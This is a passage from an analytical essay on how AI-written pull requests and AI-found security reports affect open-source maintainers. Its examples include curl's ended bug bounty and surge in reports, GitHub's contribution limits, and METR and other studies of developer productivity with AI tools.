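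Limiting pull requests to collaborators stops nearly all of them, including ones a project would want. Visual Studio Magazine's *New GitHub Switch Limits Repo Issue Creation to Collaborators Only* (2026) quotes a developer who called that option "anti-OSS" (OSS is open-source software) and said it would shut out new members. Others replied that maintainers had always been free to refuse contributions. They are right, and some projects publish code only for others to read. But GitHub concedes that restrictions can affect well-meaning first-time contributors the most. It plans to lift the cap automatically for people with an older account or a previously accepted change, which won't help people with neither.

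GitHub also has a stake in AI contributions because it sells the coding assistant Copilot. InfoQ quotes Stefan Prodan, a maintainer of the deployment tool Flux CD, as arguing that hosting platforms gain from inflated numbers of AI contributions and have no reason to stop them. GitHub's 2026 limits are evidence against his second point, and GitHub now counts pull requests opened by Copilot toward a user's cap. But it began letting Copilot write issues in May 2025, nine months before it gave projects the first of these controls.

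### SwiftTerm's better experience

Miguel de Icaza maintains SwiftTerm, a seven-year-old library for building terminals into other programs. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (20 November 2026), he estimates that about 80% of the pull requests he receives involve AI. The first AI-written fixes he saw, in other people's copies of the library, covered up symptoms and were not worth merging. Over the past year, most have been close to the right fix. Users who would once have complained about a bug and left him to fix it now send a detailed change, and he is grateful.

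To de Icaza, each pull request is proof that somebody ran into a real problem and cared enough to work on it. The review calculation left out this benefit. If he would otherwise have needed two hours to discover a bug and find its cause, a pull request that shows him where it is can be worth reading even if he rewrites every line. Ruiz values the same information but prefers to get it as a bug report, which is understandable after his trouble with imaginary bugs. They disagree mainly about whether it helps to attach code to that information, and less about how much outside code is worth.

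De Icaza has also made review less work. Before he reads a change closely, he has two AI systems review it at his own expense. He says they find design flaws and side effects that would take him hours to trace. If a contributor disappears after sending an important fix, he finishes it.

His account covers one library and gives no counts. SwiftTerm also has an advantage over better-known projects, because its contributors are mostly programmers who depend on it. Somebody who wants to impress employers would probably choose a more famous project, and the maintainers at EuroPython described contributors who open many pull requests on high-profile projects to improve their GitHub profiles. De Icaza also wrote ten months after Ruiz, and the models may have improved in that time. The curl project saw a similar change in its security reports, as worthless ones gave way to more good ones than its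 maintainers could easily handle. But the pull requests marked as slop had not become noticeably rarer by July.

De Icaza has also had a contribution rejected. He sent a small, tested fix to Godot, an open-source game engine, and disclosed that he had used AI. The project turned it down because its rules did not allow AI use. His team now keeps 60 to 80 such improvements in its own private copy, which agents have made trivial to maintain. Developers used to send fixes to a project partly to avoid reapplying them after every release, and agents have weakened that reason. De Icaza adds that rules about how people wrote their code punish those who are honest about it and encourage everyone else to keep quiet.

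### Where the next maintainers come from

Projects also use pull requests to find new maintainers. A newcomer fixes something small, learns from the review, comes back with something harder and eventually reviews other people's work. Palisadoes, which runs several open-source projects, says in its contribution guide that its maintainers will help a newcomer with a task even when they could finish it faster themselves, because they see the help as a long-term investment. According to the guide, AI-written submissions defeat that purpose, since the maintainers could ask an agent directly and the contributor learns little.

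Investing in new contributors can be worth more than the code they submit. In the harsher version of the calculation, a good change saved 40 minutes, and review saved as much time as it took only if 75% of submissions were good. If one in every 100 good submissions also brings in somebody who later does 200 hours of work for the project, that adds an average of 120 minutes per good submission. Each is then worth 160 minutes, and the threshold falls to 19%. If only one in 1,000 brings in such a person, a good submission is worth 52 minutes and the threshold is 58%. A project that shuts out strangers because their code isn't worth reading may be right about the code but still lose more time than it saves, depending on how many of them would have stayed.

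These rates are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones since agents arrived. The real rates were never high, since most people in the survey that Lerner and Tirole cite contributed only once. There are signs that they are falling. Many projects label easy tasks "good first issue" to attract beginners. InfoQ also quotes Craig McLuckie, a co-founder of the software company Stacklok, who said that the label used to bring in engineers who grew into regular contributors, and now brings a pile of low-quality AI-written code within 24 hours.

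In *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software*, Li, Chase and colleagues (2026) report something similar from unitaryHACK, a yearly event where newcomers work on quantum-computing projects. Each year they asked participating maintainers whether the event had been more work than expected.

| Year | Maintainers who had more work than expected |
|---|---:|
| 2023 | 0 of 8 |
| 2024 | 2 of 7 |
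| 2025 | 4 of 14 |
| 2026 | 5 of 10 |

The numbers are far too small to establish a trend, and the organisers had already limited each participant to four open pull requests in 2026. But in their comments, the maintainers described spending time explaining why they had rejected poor work and, even when the work was acceptable, finding out how contributors had used AI. They could have spent that time teaching. This matters particularly in quantum software, where 82% of public projects depended on a single person for maintenance, according to a survey cited by Li and colleagues.

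Teaching has also become harder and less rewarding. One mentor quoted in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* said that mistakes in a newcomer's code used to show what the person had misunderstood, and that AI now hides those misunderstandings. According to the AI policy of webpack, a JavaScript tool, a contributor who passes a reviewer's comments to a language model doesn't grow. Wasser reports that the maintainers at EuroPython talked less about lost time than about losing contact with people, which for many of them had been the best part of the work. In an interview with SpecStory, Hashimoto discussed a contributor who left after harsh comments on a poor pull request. Hashimoto regretted it and said he would have been more patient ten years earlier.

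Afroz and colleagues fear that projects will protect themselves in ways that harm them later. In their survey of 229 open-source practitioners, 71% said they were likely to close suspicious submissions without review, but only 34% said they were likely to bring in more people to sort submissions. Closing a submission takes almost no effort, while bringing in more people requires volunteers most projects don't have. A project that restricts outside contributions may run well for years before anyone notices that it has gained no new maintainers. This worry is reasonable, but it is still a prediction, because the restrictions at Ghostty and tldraw are less than a year old.

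Newcomers may be able to join a project in ways other than writing code. Wolf suggests that GitHub could give more credit for sorting bug reports or improving documentation, and WordPress already credits people for testing and support. Maintainers spend much of their time judging other people's proposals, so somebody who has sorted bug reports for a year may be better prepared to maintain a project than somebody who has written a lot of code. tldraw's policy still allows this kind of contribution, since outsiders can take part in discussions. It is uncertain whether people will do such work without the reward of seeing their own code in the product, because open-source projects have always struggled to get dull tasks done.

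### Effort as a screen

The second assumption was that the effort of preparing a contribution screens out careless contributors. This no longer holds for strangers who send code to well-known projects. An agent can find the right file, write the change and make the tests pass for somebody who has never used the program. SwiftTerm's contributors are still screened to some extent, but by the need to have a real problem with a specialised library, and agents haven't made such problems more common.

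Projects are now adding their own ways to screen contributors. Ghostty asks newcomers to explain themselves before they send code, GitHub's cap on pull requests makes people choose which ones to send, and a vouching system relies on the word of someone the maintainers already trust. These measures require attention or standing within the project, which fits the signalling theory, since working code no longer shows much about the person who sent it.

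The old filter required no work from maintainers, while someone has to read every request to be vouched for. The new filters may not last either, since an agent can also write a persuasive request. Wasser banned an account, evidently an agent, from a project she maintains after it commented on issues and opened dozens of pull requests within hours, work that would normally take a person weeks or months. Agents can also quickly build up the record of past contributions that GitHub wants to use as a sign of trust.

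## curl: from worthless security reports to too many good ones

Even a project that refuses strangers' code can't safely ignore a stranger who has found a security flaw. The maintainers of curl, a free program and library for transferring data over the internet, have had to judge hundreds of security reports since AI made them easy to write. By the project's estimate, perhaps 30 billion copies of curl run in phones, cars, televisions and online services. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, has worked on it full time since 2019 and posts about it most weeks. In 2025, he wrote about people using AI to send curl plausible nonsense. By April 2026, the nonsense had nearly stopped, but accurate reports were arriving faster than the maintainers could comfortably handle.

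### A bounty that became a lottery

A bug bounty pays people for reporting security flaws that the project then confirms. curl started its bounty in 2019, when finding a flaw took a skilled person a lot of time. It paid $500 for a low-severity flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one (Brockmeier, 2026, *Open source security in spite of AI*). The money came from an outside programme, the Internet Bug Bounty (Stenberg, 2025, *From suspicion to published curl CVE*), but the curl team had to spend its own time checking every report.

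A hypothetical example illustrates how AI changed the incentives. Suppose a researcher used to spend ten hours on a report that had a one-in-six chance of earning $500. The expected payment was about $83, or $8 an hour, so reporting made sense mainly for people with good reason to expect better odds. With AI, someone who doesn't understand the code can produce a report in five minutes. Even if that report has only a one-in-25 chance of being right, the expected payment is $20, or $240 an hour. If maintainers take three hours to assess each report, the time they spend per real flaw rises from 18 hours to 75.

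The top prize made this lottery more attractive, and Stenberg blamed it for reporters calling every flaw critical. A reader of Brockmeier's article suggested charging $10 for each report and paying $20 for a real one. Only people who are right more than half the time would gain from that, so it would have deterred most honest researchers too. Adding a $10 fee to the old rewards would not have deterred bad reports, because a one-in-25 chance of $500 is worth $20 on average.

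The next table collects Stenberg's figures. The 2024 report rate is worked out from his later comparisons.

| Period | Reports received | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2024 | 1.5 to 2 a week | About 15% |
| First half of 2025 | 2 a week | About 5% |
| Autumn 2025 to January 2026 | 3 to 4 a week | 3% to 5% |
| Spring 2026 | More than 7 a week | 15% to 16% |

The two low figures are consistent. *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025) gives the 5% figure, a count up to early July 2025. The 3% to 5% range comes from a February 2026 talk in which Stenberg estimated that one report in 20 or 30 was real.

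Obvious AI slop, which made up about 20% of submissions in July 2025, explains only part of the fall. If the other 80% had been as good as the 2024 reports, about 12% of all submissions would still have been real. Stenberg had also noticed more bad reports that he couldn't immediately attribute to AI, though he often suspected it.

Stenberg tried several remedies before ending the bounty. He used a form to ask reporters whether they had used AI, but after three or four honest answers people stopped admitting it. He banned some reporters, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. One report from May 2025 included a convincing but fake session from a debugger, a tool for examining a running program, and the supposedly faulty function did not exist in curl. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (Stenberg, 2026), he announced that the programme would stop on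 31 January and called the decision an attempt to reduce "terror reporting".

### Good reports without a reward

At first little changed. On 4 February Stenberg posted that ending the bounty might not make much difference. The project had also moved its security reports from HackerOne, a site built for handling them, to GitHub, a move that *curl security moves again* (Stenberg, 2026) calls a mistake. When curl returned to HackerOne in March, the reports were better. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes Stenberg on 3 April describing "less slop but lots of reports", many of them really good. Handling them took him hours every day. Later that month, Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) put the rate of reports at about double that of 2025.

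The end of the bounty is probably not the main reason. When Stenberg asked other maintainers about the trend, people from 27 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, said they saw it too. Reporters to all these projects had access to better AI tools, though not all the projects had cancelled a bounty that winter. His informal poll only reached people who follow him, so it can't show how common the change was. Ending the bounty may still have discouraged people who hoped for easy money.

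Skilled people were already using AI to find real flaws while the slop was at its worst. In September 2025 the researcher Joshua Rogers sent curl a list of more than 200 possible problems, found mostly with an AI code analyser called ZeroPath. Stenberg and his colleagues made about 50 fixes based on the list. Rogers had chosen a good tool and knew how to use it, but by spring 2026 less knowledgeable reporters could get accurate results too.

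Good reports increased after curl stopped offering a reward, which also shows that bounty hunters weren't the only people looking for flaws. curl credits reporters in its published advisories, and a company selling an AI security tool benefits from finding flaws in a widely used program. Lerner and Tirole's signalling incentive seems to work well for finding flaws, perhaps better than it ever did for fixing them.

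### Why a true report can take more work

The curl team can close a false report once it has shown that the claim is wrong. A true report starts a longer process, which Stenberg described in 2025. The security team and the reporter work out when the flaw matters and how severe it is. Somebody writes and tests a patch, finds which versions contain the flaw and which change introduced it, and writes a public advisory. The flaw gets a CVE number, which identifies it in an international catalogue of known vulnerabilities. About a week before the next release, the team warns the makers of open-source operating systems so they can prepare their own updates. The team then publishes the fixed version and the full explanation on the same day. This timing, known as coordinated disclosure, is meant to give users a fix before attackers learn the details.

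In slides from October 2026, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg estimates that each issue takes hours to days of work and notes that better reports take longer. The table compares a year like 2025 with one in which twice as many reports arrive and more of them are correct, assuming that a false report takes two hours and a true one 20. It leaves out reports of ordinary bugs, which fall between the two.

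| | 100 reports, 5% true | 200 reports, 16% true |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hours on false reports | 190 | 336 |
| Hours on true reports | 100 | 640 |
| Total hours | 290 | 976 |
| Hours per flaw repaired | 58 | 31 |

The number of reports doubles, but the work more than triples. Each repaired flaw now takes about half as many hours. Users benefit from the extra repairs, but the maintainers have to work another 686 hours.

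People often tell Stenberg to ignore anything involving AI. He replies in *ignore the slop* (2026) that a real flaw leaves users vulnerable however it was found. No law obliges an open-source project to fix it, but he and some colleagues sell support for curl, and customers pay because of the project's record. The team has another reason not to ignore minor flaws. Stenberg's *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) explains that if curl refuses to assign a CVE number to a real vulnerability, the reporter can appeal and another organisation will assign one. He adds in the same post that each announcement brings new work, because researchers immediately feed the published fixes to their AI tools to look for similar mistakes or gaps in the repair.

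In April Stenberg expected curl to publish close to 50 CVEs in 2026. By early May the project had published 188 in its history. In his weekly email of 18 September, he counted 45 so far that year, with at least 20 to come. The October release added 24, and 19 more were ready for the release due on 9 December, which would bring the year's total to 88.

Most of these flaws were minor. Anthropic had restricted access to its Mythos model in April because it was so capable at hacking, but when somebody scanned curl with Mythos for the project, the team confirmed only one flaw, of low severity. Stenberg concluded in May that the excitement about the model was mostly marketing. In October curl brought forward a release to fix its first high-severity flaw since 2023, as Stenberg announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026). In an email of 14 November he credited Anthropic with finding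 it. Even after fixing hundreds of AI-found bugs, the project could not assume that the next report would be trivial.

### A month off, then reports in public

By late May Stenberg was spending almost all his days on security reports. In *The pressure* (2026) he wrote that his wife had voiced concern about his hours for the first time, and that he worried about his colleagues. He asked companies that use curl to buy support contracts so that the project could pay more developers, but he did not expect much to change.

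The team then stopped taking vulnerability reports for all of July. *curl summer of bliss* (Stenberg, 2026) made an exception for customers with paid contracts, but anyone else with an emergency would have to wait until August. The maintainers went on holiday, reviewed old pull requests and enjoyed the work again. The month was a discouraging test of whether companies would pay for security, because no new customers signed up, according to *What the bliss taught us* (Stenberg, 2026). Stenberg concluded that commercial users weren't worried. He may be right, though many large companies would need more than a month to approve a contract, and each could also hope that another would pay.

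The pause did not permanently reduce the number of reports. Few were still arriving in late August, but about ten came in every day on one October weekend and the days after it, according to Stenberg's email of 24 October. From 26 October, curl asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity openly on GitHub, and kept only the more serious ones private. More than 90% of recent submissions had been of low or medium severity. Stenberg conceded that each report would take as much work as before and that attackers would have slightly longer to use a minor flaw. But people outside the security team could now help assess the public reports and fix the flaws.

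Public reporting seems to have brought curl new helpers. By 21 November, curl had merged code from more than 200 people in 2026, a record. Only 14 people had made ten or more accepted changes during the year, and five of them were newcomers. Stenberg thinks the public issues gave people who wanted to help more places to start, and that many of them used AI. The increase began before curl opened this previously hidden work to the public, so public reporting can't be the only cause. Stenberg now spends more time reviewing contributors' work. curl had already limited each contributor to two open pull requests after a rise in AI-assisted changes of uneven quality.

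### Finding, judging and fixing

At the February conference, Stenberg said that AI tools found bugs everything else had missed, but that the patches they proposed were never good. "A human fixes code way better than the AIs do," he said. His later posts are milder. In May he wrote that AI tools can often offer a patch, though it usually isn't a complete fix.

On 5 November, Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, a free service that checks important open-source projects, sent curl a list of 45 claimed vulnerabilities. This was the best recent test at curl, and Stenberg describes the team's assessment of the list in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026).

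| The team's verdict | Findings |
|---|---:|
| Confirmed vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The scanner had found a real problem in 41 of 45 cases, or 91%, but only 11% were vulnerabilities, partly because curl had recently become stricter about what counts as one. Some suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through a long report and write the fix. Two weeks later, 11 of the bugs were still unfixed. In the one case that was completely wrong, the scanner had the problem backwards, and its recommended change would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

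Google DeepMind's CodeMender is stronger evidence that AI can repair code. The agent looks for the cause of a flaw, writes a patch and tests it. Google announced in *Introducing CodeMender* that it had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects between April and October 2025, months before Stenberg said that AI patches were never good. But Google's researchers reviewed every patch before sending it, and the total doesn't show how many attempts failed. It also averages only 12 fixes a month across all the projects. At curl alone, AI analysis tools led to 200 to 300 bug fixes over eight to ten months, or between 20 and 38 a month.

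CodeMender's main lesson for maintainers may be that it matters who checks the model's output. A project has less left to do when it receives a patch that Google's staff have already tested than when it receives 45 machine-written reports, though the same model could produce both. A company that pays only for the scan leaves the checking, which is more expensive, to the project.

Better patches alone would save little time, because a confirmed flaw is usually quick to fix, as Stenberg notes in his slides. If writing the patch takes two of the 20 hours in the earlier example, an agent that writes it perfectly saves 10%. Most of the work is in understanding the report and deciding whether it describes a vulnerability. Stenberg also quotes an example from Contrast Security, which sells security software. An AI scan of a company's program cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Half an hour of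 a security engineer's time for each finding came to $128,000, about 400 times the cost of the scan, not including any repairs.

So Stenberg's remark still holds at curl, though less strongly than in February. The larger gap at curl is between finding a problem and judging how much it matters. AI tools have made part of that judgement easier because they now often supply a reproducer, a short program or set of steps that makes the fault appear. Reporters used to find these hard to write. Maintainers still have to decide whether anyone would use curl in the strange way the reproducer does.

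### PHP and the Linux kernel

The developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, had less control over their timetable. On 21 October 2026 they released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, which security researchers had found during audits using OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word of the flaws had got out early, and people feared that attackers would use AI to work out the details before websites could update. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) describes how the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily restricted access to their sites. Stenberg also had to update PHP on his blog, in the same week that reports to curl reached ten a day.

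At curl, most of the extra work fell on the maintainers. In the PHP case, website operators also had to respond urgently, because of the leak as well as the flaws. Coordinated disclosure depends on everyone who knows about a flaw keeping quiet until the fix is ready. That gets harder when other people can find the same flaw with the same tools.

The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, ran into this problem with duplicates. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds complained that AI-found reports had made its private security mailing list almost unmanageable, because different people kept finding the same flaws with the same tools. Reporters can't see each other's messages on a private list, and somebody has to answer every duplicate. Under the kernel's current rules, people should treat flaws they found with AI as public knowledge and report them to the developers responsible. Torvalds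 also urged them to add something of their own, ideally a patch.

The rule makes sense if other people can easily find the same flaw. It is riskier when somebody has used an unusual method or an unreleased model, because attackers could learn something new from the published report. curl instead bases the decision on severity, keeping serious flaws private however they were found. That protects users better in the worst cases, but the team has to handle duplicate reports of serious flaws in private.

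The three projects also pay for repairs differently. Companies such as Intel, Google and Red Hat employ most of the people who write kernel code, so employers pay for much of the repair work there. The PHP Foundation, which collects money from businesses that use the language, pays several of PHP's core developers, and its sponsors probably paid for part of the October fixes. The websites' owners paid their own staff to install them.

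Customers who buy support for curl pay for the work of Stenberg and some of his colleagues, and volunteers do the rest. Stenberg's paid job takes about 50 hours a week, including late evenings. AI companies have paid for much of the search for security problems, and some also fund security work through grants. In a collaboration with OpenAI, a security engineer from the firm Trail of Bits spent a week examining curl and gave the team 22 issues to work through.

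curl has found something to sell, however. Many companies don't want to install every new version, so Stenberg copies security fixes into three older ones, a product called Rock-solid curl. In August he prepared 93 of these fixes, for customers only. Every new vulnerability makes the product more useful, and in October he noticed slightly more interest in it. It also adds to his work, since he has to adapt many of the fixes more than once. The income depends on companies wanting old versions kept safe, which few small libraries can count on.

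### Finding without fixing

The fifth assumption was that people who find faults help to repair them. This held best when the finder was a user affected by the fault. Someone whose downloads kept failing wanted the fix, could test it and sometimes wrote it. Stenberg points out that AI tools tend to find problems no user has ever run into. The person who reports one may want credit or may be testing a tool, and neither requires repairing anything. According to his slides, the reports rarely contain fixes.

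At curl, the assumption no longer describes most people who report security flaws, although they do more than they used to, supplying reproducers and occasional patches. It still partly describes the wider community. Since October, volunteers have taken AI-found bugs from the public list and proposed fixes, often with AI's help. These volunteers are usually not the people who found the bugs, and a maintainer still has to review their fixes. curl is also well known enough to attract volunteers within weeks, but a library with one tired maintainer may not be.

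Bare reports are now accurate much more often, but each one saves maintainers less searching than before because they can run the same scanners themselves. On 5 December, four days before a release, the curl team had just received another 25 findings from Anthropic's scanner. All were of low severity, and the team put them aside until after the release.

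## Experiments on maintainers who use AI

The curl team could set 25 findings aside for a few days, but somebody still has to work through them. Maintainers have the same AI tools as the people who send them reports and code, so they might keep up if those tools made maintenance quicker. In Koren and colleagues' model, a large enough fall in the cost of maintaining packages would offset the lost rewards.

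Studies of tools from before 2025 are mainly of historical interest, because most of those tools suggested code as a programmer typed, while current agents can carry out whole tasks. Malo and colleagues calculate that the length of benchmark tasks leading agents can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every 129 days since 2023. At that rate, agents in December 2026 can handle tasks roughly 16 times as long as agents could in mid-2025.

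### Free Copilot for some maintainers

When GitHub opened its coding assistant Copilot to the public in June 2022, most people had to pay $10 a month after a trial. Maintainers of the most popular public projects got it for free, and GitHub used a secret ranking to decide which projects qualified. *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues, 2024) used that ranking to study how Copilot changed maintainers' work between July 2022 and July 2024. The version of Copilot it studied is now outdated, but the study's design is still one of the most convincing in this field.

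Comparing people who use Copilot with people who don't would be misleading, because those who try new tools may be more energetic or have more code to write. A cutoff for free access largely avoids this problem. Suppose GitHub gave free Copilot access to maintainers of the top 1,000 projects. The projects ranked 990 and 1,010 are almost equally popular. Their maintainers don't know the ranking formula or the cutoff, so they can't push a project over it, and which side a project lands on is close to chance. If maintainers' work changes abruptly at the cutoff, free Copilot is the likely cause, because nothing else should change there. The result applies to projects near the cutoff and may not hold for much more or less popular ones.

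Hoffmann and colleagues took a sample of 50,032 maintainers and compared those within 100 ranks of the real cutoff. For maintainers who qualified, the share of public GitHub activity spent on coding was 5.4 percentage points higher, up from about 44%. The share spent on project management, which includes discussing issues and reviewing pull requests, was 10 points lower, down from about 40%. Both effects were strongest in the first year and then shrank.

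Hoffmann and colleagues interpret this as relief for overburdened maintainers, who could ask Copilot instead of each other and return to the coding they prefer. But the data measure actions, not hours, and a maintainer who reviews fewer pull requests may be leaving them for someone else. Maintainers with free access also moved towards smaller projects. They worked with about 17 fewer people per project, compared with a usual 22, and tried about 15 more projects that were new to them. A large project with a queue of pull requests would have lost some of their attention.

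The size of the effect is also hard to explain. Free access raised the share of maintainers near the cutoff who ever used Copilot from about 10% to 16%. If Copilot affected only its users, that 16% would have had to cut project management by more than 60 points each to lower the whole group's average by 10 points, but they probably started at only around 40. Some of the change could have spread to colleagues, since maintainers of the same project would usually have qualified together, or the estimate may be too high. Hoffmann and colleagues got similar results with other statistical methods, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size. GitHub helped fund the study, and two of the five authors worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft.

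### When everyone else has the tool too

*AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) studied Microsoft's open-source projects around June 2021, when GitHub released a preview of Copilot. GitHub recommended the preview for only some programming languages, so the study compared projects in those languages with projects in others. Among less active contributors, those who had previously contributed least increased their commits by 43.5% and their pull requests by 17.7%. The most experienced developers reviewed 6.5% more code and made 19% fewer commits of their own. Pull requests also needed 2.4% more reworking before projects could accept them.

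The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Hoffmann and colleagues compared maintainers with and without free access to Copilot, but both groups received pull requests from the same public, some of whom also used it. Any extra work those people created affected both groups, so the comparison doesn't measure it. Xu and colleagues studied a tool that became available to everyone on a project at once, so their results include the extra work. A maintainer may well gain from having AI herself and lose from everyone else having it. Since nearly everyone can now use AI, the study by Xu and colleagues is closer to a maintainer's situation, although the tool they studied is even older.

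Song and colleagues also studied whole projects in *The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development* (2024), using GitHub's records of Copilot use. The research review *AI and jobs* (2025) reports their results from 4.9 million monthly observations of open-source projects. After projects adopted Copilot, code contributions rose by 5.9% and coordination time rose by 8%. If the 8% is the increase for each contribution, total coordination time rose by about 14%. Some of that may be time a pull request spent waiting, which takes less of a maintainer's effort than time spent working on it.

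Copilot led people to do more maintenance on open-source packages. *The Impact of Large Language Models on Open-source Innovation* (2024) compared packages in Python, where Copilot was expected to help, with packages in R. In its main estimates, maintenance contributions increased about 1.7 times as much as new development. These estimates don't show how long each contribution took to write or review.

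### Timing developers on their own projects

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, directly measured how long tasks took. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, which took about two hours each. The researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task, with equal odds. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best tools available between February and June 2025.

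Counts of lines or pull requests can rise because AI writes longer code or because people split their work into smaller pieces. METR avoided this problem by having developers define each task before the coin flip. The recorded time also included any changes they made after another developer reviewed the result.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had done so by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted a reduction of nearly 40%.

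METR's developers were wrong by 39 percentage points about how much time AI had saved them on work they had recently finished, so we should be cautious about surveys. Respondents to the Linux Foundation's survey also believed that AI saved them a lot of time. They may be right, since they had newer tools.

The trial was a hard test for AI because the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards, and the developers already knew them well. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues warn that the result doesn't show how AI affects other developers or what later models can do. Still, the developers resembled the maintainers of important open-source software, who also know a large project well and have to meet its standards.

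### Why METR could not simply repeat the trial

In August 2025 METR began a larger experiment with 57 developers, 143 projects and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they don't trust the results as a measure of how much AI now helps. The table shows the estimates from METR (2026) beside the original result. The confidence interval is the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data.

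| Group | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both follow-up estimates suggest that AI saved time, but neither rules out that it made no difference. Both probably underestimate the time saved, because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so developers gave up less money by refusing.

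An experiment can understate how much AI helps if developers hold back tasks that AI would speed up. For example, a developer might have ten two-hour tasks, with AI halving the time for four and making no difference to the other six. AI then saves her 20% overall. If she holds back two of the four tasks that AI speeds up, the measured saving is 12.5%. If she holds back all four, it is zero.

The method had other problems by then. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, or ran several agents at once, so they couldn't easily say how long a single task had taken. METR concluded that AI probably saved developers more time in early 2026 than in early 2025, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much more. That seems right. The refusals show how much developers value AI, but the first trial showed that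 they can value a tool that slows them down.

METR has since tried other methods. In one, a researcher had a language model estimate how long tasks in 5,305 transcripts of seven METR staff working with the agent Claude Code in January 2026 would have taken without AI. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) reports time savings of 1.5 to 13 times, but describes them as a soft upper limit and puts the true productivity gain substantially lower. One likely reason is that people give agents tasks they would never have spent hours on themselves.

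METR's newest experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), has no group working without AI. The pilot, published on 30 November, randomly assigned participants to use either Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or its Claude Opus 4.6 while trying to make a program for training an AI model run faster. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This suggests that better models still save people a lot of time on a task with a clear, measurable goal. Much of maintenance, such as deciding whether to support Portuguese dates for the next ten years, has no such goal.

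METR's experiments measured the work maintainers do when they make changes themselves. None of the experiments timed people reviewing other people's code.

### Faster for two months, more complex for longer

Using AI to save time now can also create work later. To look for this effect, *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) followed 806 GitHub projects that began using Cursor's newer AI features between January 2024 and March 2025, and compared them with 1,380 similar projects that didn't. Most adopted Cursor in August 2024 or later, so the study covers the period when agents were beginning to replace older tools.

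The method compares changes in projects that adopt Cursor with changes in similar projects that haven't. Suppose a project's monthly commits rise from 100 to 150 after it adopts Cursor, while those of similar projects rise from 100 to 120. The project would probably have reached 120 anyway, so the estimated effect of Cursor is the increase from 120 to 150, or 25%. Because projects adopted Cursor at different times, one that adopted it in July can serve as a comparison until then for one that adopted it in May. This makes it less likely that a general change in June will look like an effect of AI.

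A study by He and colleagues found that projects added three to five times as many lines of code in their first month using Cursor as they otherwise would have. After two months the gain had disappeared. But warnings from programs that check code for likely mistakes rose by 30%, a measure of the code's complexity rose by 41%, and both stayed higher. The study also found that projects with more warnings and more complex code later developed more slowly.

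The tool may not have caused all of the early burst, because a team might install it just when it is planning a lot of work. Matching projects on their activity over the previous six months, as He and colleagues did, can't reveal such plans. The lasting increase in complexity is harder to explain this way, since it remained after they allowed for how fast each project was developing.

Complex code slows maintainers down because they have to understand it every time they change it. Suppose the burst saves a maintainer 60 hours, but the more complex code makes her 40 hours of monthly upkeep take 10% longer. She then loses four hours a month, which cancels the saving after 15 months. The projects in this study were often small, with a median of three contributors, so many may not have lasted that long, but a widely used library usually does.

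In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (January 2026), Agarwal, He and Vasilescu used the same method to study agents that open pull requests themselves, such as OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Devin. Most of the projects adopted agents in the spring and summer of 2025, and the data run to November of that year. Agarwal and colleagues separated projects with no sign of earlier AI tools from those that had already used an AI code editor.

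| Average change after adopting agents | Agents were the first AI tool | Already used an AI editor |
|---|---:|---:|
| Projects | 401 | 117 |
| Commits | +36% | +3% |
| Lines added | +77% | −6% |
| Warnings | +18% | +19% |
| Complexity | +35% | +43% |

Projects new to AI sped up, and some of that gain lasted for at least six months. Among projects that already used an AI editor, the changes in commits and lines of code were too small to distinguish from chance. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that these projects had already got most of the benefit. They were also larger and more popular, so review may have limited how much agent-written code they could accept. That would fit the weak-link explanation for why a large increase in code has led to only a small increase in releases.

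Complexity rose in both groups, but the evidence that agents caused the rise is weaker for projects with an AI editor. Two months before the first pull request from an agent, their code was already more complex than code in the comparison group, which had only 73 projects. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, agents completed fewer tasks on code that agents had changed, which suggests that complex code would still matter somewhat, though perhaps less, if agents did all the later work.

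### Savings on writing, uncertainty about the rest

The evidence that AI saves time is strongest for writing code. The table sorts the findings by maintainer task.

| Task | What researchers found | Has AI lowered the cost? |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a change | Slower in early 2025, probably faster since | Probably, by an unknown amount |
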